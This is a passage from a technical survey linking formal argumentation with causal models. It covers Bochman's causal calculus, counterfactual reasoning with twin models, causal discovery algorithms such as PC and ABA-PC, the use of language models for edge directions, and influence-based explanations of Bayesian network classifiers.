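The definition also permits causal loops. If A causes B and B causes A, then {A, B} is a causal model in which each proposition is the only cause of the other. This is hard to accept if A and B are fires in neighbouring houses, since neither fire could have started without the other already burning. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) also gives an example of a causal theory with a model that contradicts everyday causal reasoning.

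### Bochman's equivalence

A cause of ¬A is a reason to reject A, much like an attack on A. In *Propositional Argumentation and Causal Reasoning*, Bochman (2005) shows that argumentation and causal reasoning are equivalent under specific conditions. He constructs a series of argumentation systems by gradually enriching the language of the arguments and its underlying logic. One special case is *assumption-based argumentation*, in which an argument can be attacked only through the assumptions it rests on. The equivalence holds for a stronger system whose language has all the classical connectives, including "and", "or" and "not". Its causal counterpart is the system of Giunchiglia et al. (2004).

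The language matters because Dung's abstract arguments have no negations. Classical logic also changes the causal side. In the version that Bochman and colleagues describe, the condition for a model becomes

v = Th(Δ(v))

where Th adds all logical consequences, and v must be consistent. A proposition then belongs to the model if it follows logically from propositions that have causes there.

Two rules of inference are basic to this kind of reasoning. If *a* causes *A*, then any larger set of propositions that includes *a* also causes *A*. And if *a* causes *A*, and *a* and *A* together cause *B*, then *a* causes *B*. Because of the first rule, a modeller has to account for possible obstacles in the causal rule itself. For example, "the switch is on" can't be the whole cause of a lit lamp if a power cut would keep the lamp dark.

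*Defaults* are the main link to assumption-based argumentation. A default is an assumption that must hold unless something causes its negation. For example, a doctor might assume by default that a patient has no infection, and drop the assumption if the patient develops symptoms of one.

The equivalence lets researchers use definitions and results from one field in the other, but it doesn't make every attack a causal claim about the world. In Dung's dispute about the peace talks, z attacks y. As a causal rule, this would mean that accepting z is a reason to reject y, not that one speaker's words caused the other government's policy.

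In *Abstract Dialectical Argumentation Among Close Relatives*, Bochman also translates a more general kind of framework, the abstract dialectical framework, into the causal calculus. Each argument in such a framework has its own acceptance condition, stated in terms of the arguments linked to it. This condition closely resembles a structural equation and can express support and joint effects as well as attack.

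### From background assumptions to arguments

*Argumentation-based Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Bengel, Blümel and colleagues, 2022) gives a six-step procedure that starts from a causal model and uses only Dung's attack relation. The procedure requires every variable to be true or false.

1. *Write the equations as logical formulas.* Each endogenous variable v gets a formula v ↔ φ, where φ does not contain v. The formulas form the set K.
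2. *Choose background assumptions.* Each exogenous variable gets at least one, that it is true or that it is false. A modeller who is unsure includes both. K and the assumptions together form a *causal knowledge base*.
3. *Add the observation* to K.
4. *Construct the arguments.* An argument is a pair (Φ, ψ). Φ is a minimal set of assumptions that, together with K, entails the conclusion ψ without contradiction.
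5. *Draw the attacks.* One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the negation of one of the other's assumptions.
6. *Find the stable extensions.* A statement follows from the observation if every stable extension contains an argument for it.

The last step relies on a theorem by Claudette Cayrol. Each stable extension corresponds to one maximal set of assumptions consistent with K and the observation, so it represents one way of giving up no more assumptions than necessary.

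The running example is a diagnosis:

covid ↔ corona

flu ↔ influenza

fever ↔ covid ∨ flu

chills ↔ fever

short of breath ↔ covid ∧ at risk

Here *corona* and *influenza* are the viruses, and *at risk* means that the patient is prone to breathing trouble. All three are exogenous. By default the patient has neither virus, but we can assume either that the patient is at risk or that they are not, because nobody knows which is true.

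To represent an intervention, the modeller replaces one formula before constructing the arguments. Shortness of breath normally implies chills, because it implies covid, and covid causes the fever that leads to chills. If the patient has taken ibuprofen, the modeller sets *fever* to false, and shortness of breath then implies no chills. By contrast, observing that a patient has no fever would rule out both diseases.

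### A counterfactual query

Suppose the patient has a fever, and we want to know whether they would have had one if a vaccine had prevented covid. Pearl's standard method has three steps. *Abduction* infers which values the exogenous variables could have, given the fever. *Action* replaces the equation for covid with the value false. *Prediction* recomputes whether the patient has a fever.

Bengel and colleagues use Pearl's alternative, a *twin model*, which does all this in a single framework. It keeps the original equations to describe what happened and adds a copy of each, with the endogenous variables starred, to describe what would have happened. Both sets of equations share the exogenous variables, because the vaccine would not have changed which viruses the patient was exposed to. The modeller adds the observed fever to the original set, sets covid* to false in the copy, and checks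 whether fever* follows.

Three arguments matter:

| Argument | Assumption | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | no corona | fever* | none of the three |
| a₂ | no influenza | corona | a₁ and a₃ |
| a₃ | no corona | influenza | a₂ |

In argument a₁, the patient has a fever, so if there is no corona virus, there must be influenza. The influenza virus is also present in the starred half, where it causes flu* and then fever*.

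The framework has two stable extensions, {a₁, a₃} and {a₂}. The first contains an argument for fever* and the second does not, so fever* doesn't follow. Its negation doesn't follow either. The vaccine would have prevented the fever if covid caused it, but not if flu did.

If the patient is also short of breath, the answer changes. Only covid causes shortness of breath in this model, so there is now an argument for *corona* that needs no assumptions. Nothing can attack it, and it defeats a₁ and a₃. One extension remains, and it implies that the vaccine would have prevented the fever. (Bengel and colleagues call the query for fever* true at this point, which must be a slip, because the negation of fever* follows.) Strictly, a₁ and a₃ no longer meet the definition of an argument, because their assumption contradicts the evidence. Bengel and colleagues still draw them, which helps the user see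 why the flu explanation fails.

Bengel and colleagues prove that the twin model always gives the same answer as the three-step method under the same assumptions, but whether that answer is right depends on those assumptions. Shortness of breath shows that the patient has covid but doesn't rule out flu as well. The method ignores this possibility because it gives up the assumption of no influenza only when the observations require it. If corona has a probability of 0.1 and influenza 0.2, independently of each other and of the patient's risk, then the chance that the fever would have occurred without covid is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, given only the fever. Given shortness of breath as well, the chance is still 0.2, whereas the default method rules out the fever occurring without covid.

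Once the framework exists, a user can find the answer from the attacks alone, which Bengel and colleagues count as an advantage. But much of the causal reasoning happens earlier, when a program works out which conclusions each set of assumptions entails. Every new observation also requires a new framework. The full framework is infinite, because any logical consequence can be a conclusion, so a display must show only the arguments that bear on the query. The number of extensions can double with each independent exogenous variable for which both assumptions are available.

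### Argumentative causal graphs

*Argumentation and Causal Models in Human-Machine Interaction* (Munro, Bloch and colleagues, 2022) keeps one argument per variable but uses the framework to compute which arguments to accept. It translates between Dung's frameworks and a restricted class of causal models called *argumentative causal graphs*. A model belongs to this class if each variable is either true or false, its equations contain no "or", and its graph has no loops.

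Their example is a program that advises whether a patient needs a PCR test for covid. "No symptoms" and "vaccinated" each attack "a PCR test is necessary". "Aches" attacks "no symptoms", "close contact" attacks "vaccinated", and "loss of taste" attacks both.

To turn a loop-free framework into a causal model, one creates an endogenous variable for each argument, with the value 1 if the argument is accepted. An argument with attackers is accepted exactly when none of them is:

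PCR test = ¬no symptoms ∧ ¬vaccinated

Each argument without attackers copies its value from its own exogenous variable. This lets a user switch the argument off and see what changes, which Dung's theory doesn't provide for.

To translate a causal model into a framework, one tests each pair of endogenous variables by setting the first to 1 and every other variable except the second to 0. If the second is then 0 in every situation considered, the first attacks it. Munro and colleagues prove that translating a framework into a causal model and back returns the original framework, provided the situations considered include one in which all the unattacked arguments hold. Otherwise, an argument that is always switched off would seem to be attacked by every other argument.

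They describe the result as an equivalence, but the proof covers only round trips that start from a framework. A trip that starts from a causal model can fail. The lamp from the first section meets all three conditions if the switch and the power have endogenous copies:

lamp = switch ∧ power

The test for the switch sets it to 1 and the power to 0. The lamp is then 0, so the switch counts as an attacker, and so does the power for the same reason. Translating back gives

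lamp = ¬switch ∧ ¬power

which is a lamp that lights only when both are off. The modeller can avoid this by using variables for the obstacles, "the switch is off" and "the power is off", each of which attacks the lamp. The stone-throwing model doesn't qualify as written, because its equation for the bottle contains an "or", but it too can be rewritten with extra variables such as "the bottle stays whole".

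Munro and colleagues also examine how the translation affects explanations. Fan and Toni define an explanation of an argument as an admissible set that contains it. An explanation is *compact* if it has no superfluous members. The PCR test has two compact explanations: loss of taste alone, or aches together with close contact. After translation, the members of any compact explanation, besides the argument being explained, are enough to guarantee the outcome in every situation the user considers possible.

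However, they may no longer be a minimal set. Suppose someone objects that the aches come from running a marathon, and the patient replies that he didn't run one. The second explanation must now include this reply, because in argumentation the aches have to be defended against the objection. The reply is superfluous in the causal model, where setting "aches" and "close contact" to 1 is enough because the intervention makes them true directly.

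Neither formalism records the order in which people put their arguments forward. *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* adds this order by rewriting loop-free frameworks in an *action language*, a logic for describing how events change a situation. Each statement becomes an event. If the patient mentions his aches, then the close contact and finally the loss of taste, then unlike a graph without times, the rewritten framework can show that the second statement makes the test necessary and the third comes too late to change anything.

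### When causes are not enough: the storm case

Causal rules often refer to things at different levels of generality. A lender's rule might mention "employed people", while the application form lists "nurse". A nurse is a kind of employed person, and because this relation isn't causal, no causal rule can connect the two. *Arguments using ontological and causal knowledge* (Besnard, Cordier and Moinard, 2014) therefore adds *ontological* links of the form "x is a kind of y".

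The example is Xynthia, a storm that killed 26 people in one group of houses in the French village of La Faute-sur-Mer in February 2010. Forecasters had predicted the storm, and its strength alone did not explain so many deaths. Investigators found that builders had put houses and a fire station in an area prone to flooding. The authorities had also told people to stay at home, although many of the traditional houses there are low.

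Besnard and colleagues have one rule that expecting very low pressure causes people to expect a strong wind, and another that expecting a natural disaster causes an alert. The two rules connect because a hurricane is both a kind of strong wind and a kind of natural disaster. Very low pressure can therefore explain why people expected a disaster, provided that a hurricane was possible.

Properties pass along these links in different directions. If a hurricane occurs, a strong wind occurs, so "occurs" passes from the specific to the general. If the whole area is flooded, so is each group of buildings in it, so "flooded" passes from the general to the specific. We can therefore infer from the flooding of the area that the fire station and the low houses are both flooded, and a rule that combines these two facts explains the large number of victims.

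An argument in this system consists of an explanation, the statement it explains, the links it uses and the condition under which it holds. An opponent can challenge any of these four parts, or use them to derive something known to be false. For example:

- *Argument:* low pressure, strong wind and a high spring tide explain the flooding.
- *Objection:* a strong wind would have set off the red alarm on my anemometer (a device that measures wind speed), and there was no alarm.
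- *Reply:* a hurricane puts anemometers out of action.

Besnard and colleagues don't compute which arguments to accept, but in Dung's theory the reply defeats the objection and so defends the first argument. A hurricane is a strong wind, so anyone who accepts the reply has another reason to accept the strong wind denied in the objection. Attacks don't show this support.

The weak point is that the condition excludes only explanations that the data contradict. For example, low pressure causes a strong wind, but this doesn't show that the wind was a hurricane. Besnard and colleagues expect a complicated case to produce many candidate explanations, and they leave criteria for comparing them, such as preferring the smallest, to future work. They had programmed most of the part that generates explanations, but not the part that settles disputes.

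### Recent work and a comparison

Courts also routinely hear disputes about causes. Pisano, Prakken and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling Cause-in-Fact in Legal Cases through Defeasible Argumentation*, model whether an act in fact caused a harm, using arguments that further information can defeat. Russo, Rapberger and Toni (2024), in *Argumentative Causal Discovery*, use assumption-based arguments about which arrows a causal graph should contain. Liu and colleagues (2026), in their paper on preemption, compute actual causes within an argumentation framework.

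The table compares the main constructions. "Loops" refers to both the causal model and the finished framework.

| Construction | What an argument is | Where attacks come from | Loops | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement explanation | a variable | changing one variable at a time | none | How would changing this variable affect that one? |
| Causal rules (Bochman) | a proposition | causes of its negation | allowed | Which propositions can hold together, each with a cause? |
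| Causal knowledge base (Bengel and colleagues) | assumptions and a conclusion | conclusions that negate an assumption | common among attacks; in the equations, only direct self-reference is banned | What follows from an observation, an intervention or a counterfactual? |
| Argumentative causal graph (Munro and colleagues) | a true-or-false variable | setting one variable to 1 and the rest to 0 | none | Which statements secure this conclusion? |
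| Causal and ontological links (Besnard and colleagues) | a conditional explanation | explanations that contradict any part of it | not ruled out | What could explain this fact, and what speaks against that explanation? |

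## When the causal graph has to be found in data

Common sense is enough to justify the arrow from job to income in the loan scorer's real-world model. But there may be nobody who can confidently draw the arrows between eight medical measurements taken from each patient, or between the columns of a sunken ship's passenger list. *Causal discovery* means trying to infer the arrows from data. Salgado and colleagues start with causal discovery and turn the resulting graph into attacks and supports. Russo and colleagues use argumentation earlier, to choose the graph.

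### What independence reveals about causes

Different causal graphs leave different patterns of independence in the data. Suppose education affects health only by raising income. Education and health are then correlated in the whole population, but they are independent among people with the same income. *Constraint-based* discovery methods test for many such independences and search for a graph that implies them.

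Usually more than one graph implies the independences found in the data. For example, the chain from education through income to health implies the same independences as the reversed chain and as a graph in which income causes both education and health. Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*, and independence tests can't tell them apart, however much data is available. For two correlated variables, the class includes graphs with either causal direction. Data on job and income alone therefore can't show which causes the other, although causal Shapley values depend on the direction.

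The exception is a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, such as the lamp. The lamp's switch and power supply are independent, but if the lamp is dark and the power is on, the switch must be off. Two causes of a common effect become dependent once we know the effect, whereas the ends of a chain become independent once we know the middle variable. In *Causal Discovery as Dialectical Aggregation*, Wei, Chen and Liao (2026) state the general rule that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unconnected causes.

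Data can reveal the direction of an arrow through colliders. If inheritances also raise income and are independent of employment, then job and inheritance are each correlated with income but not with each other. Unless a hidden variable accounts for these correlations, both arrows must point into income.

The standard algorithm, PC (named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour), works in three steps.

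1. Connect every pair of variables. Remove a connection if the pair is independent, either outright or given some set of other variables.
2. Find triples X–Y–Z in which X and Z are not connected. If the set that made X and Z independent did not include Y, make Y a collider.
3. Direct any remaining connections whose reversal would create a loop or a new collider. Leave the rest undirected.

PC relies on three assumptions. Under the *Markov condition*, each variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. Under *faithfulness*, every independence in the data comes from the graph rather than from coincidence. Under *causal sufficiency*, no hidden variable causes two of the measured ones. The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm drops the last assumption. It can draw a double-headed arrow between two variables that share a hidden cause, and it leaves more arrow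 directions undecided than PC does.

Faithfulness can fail in the stairwell light example. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the light is on half the time whether a given switch is up or down. Each switch on its own is therefore independent of the light, so PC deletes both connections to the light in its first round, even though the switches are its only causes.

### From a table of data to attacks and supports

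Salgado and colleagues use FCI as the start of a pipeline with six stages.

1. *Bin the features.* Cut each numerical feature into intervals at the points that best separate the outcomes. Give each interval or category its own yes-or-no column, such as "age below 6.5" or "male".
2. *Run FCI twice.* The columns "male" and "female" always add up to 1, and this redundancy breaks the independence test. One run therefore omits the first category of each feature and the other omits the last. Both runs force the outcome to be an effect and never a cause.
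3. *Merge the graphs.* Keep an arrow if it appears in more runs than its reverse. An arrow from a single run is enough if the other run doesn't contradict it.
4. *Label the arrows.* A positive correlation makes an arrow a support and a negative one makes it an attack. Drop correlations smaller than 0.05. Values that exclude each other, such as "male" and "female", attack each other at full strength, and the outcome becomes two opposing arguments.
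5. *Convert the supports.* Three composition rules produce a framework that contains only attacks.
6. *Sample possible worlds.* Treat each attack as present with a probability proportional to the size of its correlation. Take the top 50 combinations of attacks and find their semi-stable extensions, which accept or reject as many arguments as possible.

To see how the composition rules work, suppose that travelling first class supports a high fare with weight 0.6, a high fare supports survival with weight 0.3, and being male attacks survival with weight 0.5. Survival and death attack each other with weight 1.

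- *Support closure.* A supporter of a supporter is a supporter, and the weights multiply. First class supports survival with weight 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.
- *Support-mediated attack.* Whatever supports an attacker also attacks its target. A high fare supports survival, which attacks death, so a high fare attacks death with weight 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.
- *Defender counter-attack.* A supporter of an argument attacks that argument's attackers, with the weight of its support. A high fare therefore attacks *being male* with weight 0.3.

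The last rule is hard to justify, because an expensive ticket is no reason to doubt that a passenger was a man. The rule would make sense in a debate, where defending a claim means disputing the objections to it, but no one disputes the features of a known passenger. The weight also depends only on the support for survival, so it would be 0.3 even if men bought most of the expensive tickets.

### The Titanic and diabetes results

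Salgado and colleagues try the pipeline on two standard datasets, one of *Titanic* passengers and one of female patients from the Pima diabetes study.

| | Titanic | Pima diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 891 | 768 |
| Arguments | 17 | 17 |
| Supports | 15 | 13 |
| Attacks | 17 | 13 |
| Arguments after conversion | 18 | 18 |
| Attacks after conversion | 57 | 100 |

The two representative extensions reported for the *Titanic* have eight members each. One contains death, male, third class and a fare below 7.133, and the other contains survival, female, first class and a fare between 10.481 and 74.375. The contrasts are sensible, and the written explanations mention only sex, class and fare.

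The remaining four members, half of each extension, are the same for death and survival: age below 6.5, boarding at Cherbourg, travelling with a parent or child, and travelling with a sibling or spouse. The semantics allows this because an argument belongs to an extension if it is compatible with the other members and they can defend it, whether or not it contributed to the outcome. A reader who takes the whole set as a list of reasons will conclude that being a small child contributed to one passenger's death and another's survival. A display could avoid this misreading by showing only the members with a path of supports to the outcome.

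The diabetes extensions overlap less. Each has nine members, and they share only a blood pressure below 69. The diabetic profile has high values for glucose, insulin, body mass index, age, pregnancies, skin thickness and family history, and the other has low values for all of these.

The extensions seem to describe a typical victim and a typical survivor, although Salgado and colleagues call them local explanations, meaning explanations of individual cases. A man who travelled first class and drowned fits neither description. Explaining his case would require finding which of his own features attack or support the conclusion that he died.

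### Which system do the arrows describe?

The six stages use the features and outcomes recorded in the dataset and do not use a trained classifier. Even if a classifier ignored passenger class, the pipeline would produce the same two extensions, both containing class. It therefore explains the recorded survival outcomes rather than a model's predictions. Salgado and colleagues leave measures of fidelity to a model for future work.

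As a check, they compare their results with a pruned decision tree and with SHAP scores, and find that the same features rank highest. This is weaker support than it seems. The tree splits the diabetes data at the bin boundaries, a glucose level of about 127.5 and an age of about 28.5, but that match is expected because the binning stage chose those boundaries to separate the outcomes, much as a decision tree chooses its splits. The agreement on features mainly confirms the undisputed point that sex and glucose are strongly associated with the outcomes.

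Requiring the outcome to be an effect also causes problems when the outcome is an event in the world. Diabetes raises blood glucose, which is why doctors measure glucose to diagnose it, but the pipeline can only draw the arrow from glucose to diabetes. If the outcome were a classifier's prediction, the restriction would be correct, since a prediction can't change the measurements it came from.

For a classifier, though, the arrows into the output don't have to be inferred from correlations, because the reinforcement mould tests them directly. Causal discovery is useful for the arrows among the features, which no experiment on the classifier can reveal.

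### When the correlation has the wrong sign

Even with a perfect graph, correlation can label an arrow incorrectly. Let Z be how ill a patient is, X the dose of a medicine and Y the patient's recovery, with

X = Z + noise

Y = X − 3Z + noise

where Z and the two noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. Doctors give sicker patients more medicine. The medicine works, because raising X by 1 while leaving everything else alone raises Y by 1. Its covariance with recovery is nevertheless negative:

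Cov(X, Y) = Var(X) − 3 Cov(X, Z) = 2 − 3 = −1

The correlation is −1/√12, or about −0.29, and its absolute value is well above the cut-off of 0.05. The pipeline would therefore report that the medicine *attacks* recovery, although the medicine helps, and a patient who relied on that result would stop taking it. The reinforcement mould would make the medicine a support.

If the data include Z, a regression of Y on both X and Z gives X its correct coefficient of +1. A builder could take the signs from such coefficients instead of from raw correlations, at least where the effects are roughly linear. If Z is missing from the data, regressing on the remaining variables won't correct the sign. FCI doesn't remove the problem either, because an ordinary arrow from X to Y in its output doesn't rule out a hidden common cause.

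Salgado and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their causal discovery. They have no interventions and no known true graph to check theirs against. Both datasets are small, so the independence tests can miss real connections and find false ones. Hidden causes are plausible in both, such as wealth in the *Titanic* data and diet or exercise in the diabetes data. They conclude that their explanations are plausible hypotheses, not confirmed causal accounts. However, they mostly discuss the limits of the graph, and the sign problem would remain even if the graph were correct.

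### Using argumentation to choose the graph

Independence tests on finite data make mistakes, and the results can then contradict one another. Russo and colleagues give an example with four variables: rain, watering the plants on a roof terrace, a wet terrace and a wet street. Rain and watering both wet the terrace, the terrace wets the street, and rain also wets the street directly. Rain and watering should be independent until we know that the terrace is wet. The tests wrongly find them independent even when we know it is wet, and no graph fits all the results.

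PC-style algorithms produce a graph even when their test results conflict. Majority-PC, a variant that settles some conflicts by majority vote, returns a graph that differs from the true one and from the test results it started with. Russo and colleagues instead treat these conflicts as disputes and resolve them with assumption-based argumentation.

The assumptions include every possible arrow, the absence of a connection between each pair of variables, and every possible independence. Rules determine which assumptions attack which. Arrows that would form a loop jointly attack each arrow in it. An arrow between rain and watering attacks the assumption "rain and watering are independent", and so does a chain of arrows that connects them through the terrace. Two arrows that meet at the terrace form a collider, so they don't attack this assumption, but they do attack "rain and watering are independent,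 *given the state of the terrace*".

Russo and colleagues prove that each stable extension corresponds to exactly one loop-free graph, and that the extension accepts exactly the independences that the graph implies. Test results and expert knowledge enter as facts that every extension must satisfy. If the facts contradict one another, no stable extension exists, and the algorithm, ABA-PC, drops the weakest remaining test result repeatedly until there is one.

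The strength of a result depends on its p-value and on how many variables the test held fixed:

strength = (1 − s/(d − 2)) · γ(p)

Here s is the number of variables held fixed, d is the number of variables in the graph, and γ is a measure of confidence. It is 1/2 when p equals the significance threshold α and rises towards 1 as p moves away from it in either direction. Six of the 23 tests in the rain example come out as follows, with α = 0.05:

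| Result | p | Strength | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and watering independent | 0.45 | 0.71 | yes |
| The same, given the street | 0.52 | 0.37 | no |
| The same, given the terrace | 0.33 | 0.32 | no |
| Watering and street independent, given rain | 0.05 | 0.25 | no |
| Rain and watering independent, given terrace and street | 0.39 | 0.00 | no |
| Watering and street dependent, given rain and terrace | 0.03 | 0.00 | no |

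The algorithm finds the true graph after dropping the nine weakest results. These include all five wrong ones, but also four that were right.

The ranking worked here, but its basis is weak. When two variables are independent, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 0.52 is not better evidence of independence than 0.33. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that using p-values as strengths is common but "neither sound nor consistent". The formula also gives a strength of zero to any test that holds all the other variables fixed, however clear its result.

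### How well it does on benchmarks

Russo and colleagues tested ABA-PC on four small networks with known graphs, drawing 50 samples of 5,000 observations from each. Their main measure counts the pairs of variables for which the inferred graph would lead to a wrong answer about an intervention, so lower scores are better. Each method gets a best-case and a worst-case score because an inferred graph may leave the direction of some edges undetermined.

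| Network | Variables | ABA-PC, best to worst | Majority-PC, best to worst | Random graphs, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 9.8 to 11.0 | 3.9 to 13.9 | 7.9 to 14.0 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 0.0 to 9.3 | 5.0 to 15.0 | 7.9 to 13.9 |
| Survey | 6 | 14.2 to 16.4 | 5.1 to 20.1 | 13.1 to 22.4 |
| Asia | 8 | 11.7 to 33.5 | 15.2 to 41.0 | 25.0 to 37.2 |

Given the same test results, ABA-PC beats Majority-PC in the worst case on all four networks. In the best case, it does better on Earthquake and Asia but much worse on Cancer and Survey, where it does no better than random graphs. The paper ranks ABA-PC first of all the methods in every worst case, but in its detailed figures for Cancer, NOTEARS-MLP, a method based on neural networks, is slightly ahead at 10.2.

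The choice of independence test may matter more than the argumentation. These networks contain categorical variables, but the experiments used Fisher's z, which is designed for normally distributed measurements. When Wei and colleagues ran Majority-PC on Earthquake with a chi-squared test, which suits categorical variables, it made no errors about interventions in either case. So an unsuitable test probably caused some of the conflicts that ABA-PC resolved. Salgado and colleagues also used Fisher's z on yes-or-no columns, though they note that other tests could replace it.

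ABA-PC was the slowest method in the comparison and could not handle more than ten variables. It also assumes there are no hidden common causes, an assumption Salgado and colleagues chose FCI to avoid.

### Successors in 2026

Dropping the weakest results first discards good evidence, such as the four correct results in the rain example. In *Optimal Correcting Sets for Argumentative Causal Discovery*, Russo (2026) instead searches all the results at once for the set that can be given up with the least loss of strength. In an example with 14 tests, five of them wrong, this search gives up only wrong results and returns a single graph. However, the set with the least loss may not be the right one to give up. If a wrong result has high strength and the correct results that contradict it have low strength, the search will keep the wrong one.

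Sometimes several graphs satisfy all the accepted results. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) treats this as useful information, because the differences between the graphs show what those results leave open. An explanation could therefore draw only the attacks and supports that appear under every remaining graph, or include the others and mark them as uncertain.

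Wei and colleagues use a gradual semantics instead of extensions. Each possible connection is an argument with an acceptability between 0 and 1, and evidence of independence attacks it. The attack's strength is

σ = (p − α)/(1 − α)

if p is at least α, and 0 otherwise. With their settings, each round multiplies the connection's acceptability by 1 − σ/2. An attack can also weaken neighbouring connections that would link the same two variables through a third. After up to 20 rounds, the algorithm keeps connections with an acceptability of at least 0.05.

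The algorithm is meant to avoid PC's irreversible deletions, but Wei and colleagues prove that acceptability can only fall, so a weakened connection never recovers. If its neighbours are ignored, a connection that starts at 1 survives 20 rounds if its p-value is below about 0.31. The direct attacks thus work like PC with a more lenient threshold. With unlimited rounds, every connection with a p-value above α would fall to zero, so the result depends on when the algorithm stops.

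It scales much better, to networks of 76 variables. On a 27-variable insurance network with 5,000 observations, Wei and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.736 for finding the right connections, against 0.666 for PC. (F1 combines the share of proposed connections that are right with the share of true ones found; 1 is perfect.) But PC scored 0.727 in a separate experiment on the same network and sample size, which almost eliminates the advantage. With only 1,000 observations, the lead over PC was clearer, at 0.638 to 0.541. The comparison with ABA-PC is less informative, because ABA-PC's scores match the 2024 figures divided by the number of arrows, so they apparently come from the old experiments with the unsuitable test.

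### Adding a language model's opinion

Independence tests often leave the direction of an arrow undetermined, even when anyone who knows what the variables mean could determine it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Li and Russo (2026) give a language model the names and descriptions of the variables, but no data, and have it list arrows that must or must not exist. They run the model five times and keep only the arrows that appear on all five lists. These can set the direction of a connection that survived the independence tests but can't create a new connection.

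Published benchmark graphs are probably in the models' training data, so a good score on them could be a feat of memory. To reduce this risk, Li and Russo generated 54 random graphs and matched each one to real concepts in CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web. A model may know the individual claims but is unlikely to have seen the whole graph. The F1 scores for arrows, with directions from Google's gemini-2.5-flash, were:

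| Variables | Majority-PC | Majority-PC with language model | ABA-PC | ABA-PC with language model | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.602 | 0.795 | 0.671 | 0.812 | 0.628 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.627 | 0.612 | 0.653 | 0.439 |
| 15 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.654 | 0.356 |

The language model's directions help both algorithms, most on the smallest graphs. Argumentation adds less, and on the largest graphs Majority-PC, which doesn't use it, does slightly better by this measure. At every graph size, ABA-PC with the language model needs the fewest corrections to reach the true graph. The last column uses a different method of questioning the language model, run only once per graph.

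These conditions favoured the language model, because the variable descriptions came from another model that had been given the true graph and told not to reveal the links. Li and Russo therefore call this a high-information condition, not a realistic one. However, gemini-2.5-flash is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might supply better directions.

Li and Russo present the language model as a fallible expert whom the data can overrule, but in the current program this happens only when the tests have already removed the connection in question. Otherwise the algorithm treats the model's direction as fixed and drops test results where necessary to fit it. When the model's directions were poor and the test results good, adding the directions lowered F1 by 0.122 on average. The obvious remedy, which Li and Russo leave to future work, is to give the model's claims a strength that the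 algorithm can weigh against the tests.

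## Explaining Bayesian and neural classifiers: methods and test results

A Bayesian network classifier already contains a graph, so there is no need to search for one in data. Some of its variables are observations, such as a baby's symptoms, and the others are classifications, such as the baby's disease. Given the observations, the classifier assigns each classification its most probable value. The researchers who devised the reinforcement mould first tried its forerunners on such classifiers.

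The arrows in such a network usually run from disease to symptom, because the disease makes the symptom more likely. The classifier computes from symptom to disease, so Rago and colleagues reverse the arrows to get the influences. An arrow from grunting to lung disease then represents a step in the computation, not a medical cause.

Some influences pass through intermediate classifications, such as the condition of the lungs. Rago and colleagues keep these in the explanation because otherwise two very different systems, such as a Bayesian network and a neural network, would get the same explanation whenever their inputs and outputs matched. The designers of the Bayesian network chose and named its intermediate variables, so these don't need the alignment maps that hidden units require.

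### Critical and potential influences

In *Relation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020), Albini, Rago and colleagues sorted influences by whether changing the source could change the target's value.

- An influence is *critical* if every other value of the source would change the target, with the target's other influencers left as they are.
- An influence is *potential* if it is not critical, but there is some combination of values for the other influencers at which moving the source away from its present value would also move the target away from its present value.

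The paper's example is a university that admits or rejects applicants based on four yes-or-no features. The paper lists all 16 possible cases, and a points system reproduces every decision. Applicants get two points for work experience, two for meeting the required grade average, one for passing the entrance exam and one for applying for the first time, and they need at least four points to be admitted.

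| Applicant has | Decision | Critical | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | reject | none | all four |
| work experience | reject | grades | exam, first application |
| exam, first application | reject | work experience, grades | none |
| everything | admit | none | all four |

When every variable has two values and no intermediate variables complicate matters, a critical influence is one that passes the but-for test. No feature passes it for the applicant with nothing, as with the loan applicant whose diagram had no arrows to the decision. Potential influences fill this gap by showing that each feature could matter once something else had changed.

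Albini and colleagues prove that a user can work through potential influences step by step. If nothing is critical and the user changes a potential influencer without changing the decision, the number of critical influences can't fall and the number of potential ones can't rise. If the applicant with nothing gains work experience, her grades become critical, and better grades then get her in. But if she starts with the exam instead, she needs at least three changes in all, and she can't tell this from the explanation because all four potential influences look alike.

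Critical influences also avoid a problem with chains of supports. In the dog bite story, the link from button to explosion isn't critical, because pressing with the other hand would also have set off the bomb. Albini and colleagues prove that if only one path connects two variables and every link on it is critical, any change to the first variable changes the last.

They compare their method with *prime implicant* explanations, which are minimal sets of values that guarantee the outcome whatever the other values are. The applicant with nothing has five of these, for example "no work experience and poor grades". To be admitted, she has to change at least one value in each set, and gaining work experience and better grades does this. The five sets therefore contain more information than the single diagram about the effect of changing several values at once, although she has to work out for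 herself which changes are enough.

In a binary classifier without intermediate variables, the critical influencers are exactly the values that appear in every minimal sufficient explanation. If one of these explanations omits a value, it guarantees the outcome without that value, so changing the value alone can't change the outcome. Conversely, if changing a value alone doesn't change the outcome, the remaining values are sufficient, so some minimal sufficient explanation omits that value.

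### Voting records, parole and sick babies

Albini and colleagues tested the method on three classifiers. One predicts from 16 votes whether a member of the US Congress is a Republican or a Democrat, with 89.3% accuracy. Another predicts from eight features whether a prisoner will violate parole, with 87.3% accuracy. Both are *naive*, which means that they treat the features as independent once the class is known. The remaining one uses Child, a published network that relates six diseases of babies to seven observations through intermediate variables. The paper's counts give the following figures:

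| | Votes | Parole | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 435 | 675 | 1,080 |
| Cases with at least one critical influence | 60 | 128 | 1,080 |
| Average share of variables in the explanation | 76% | 75% | 86% |
| Minimal sufficient explanations per case | 311 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

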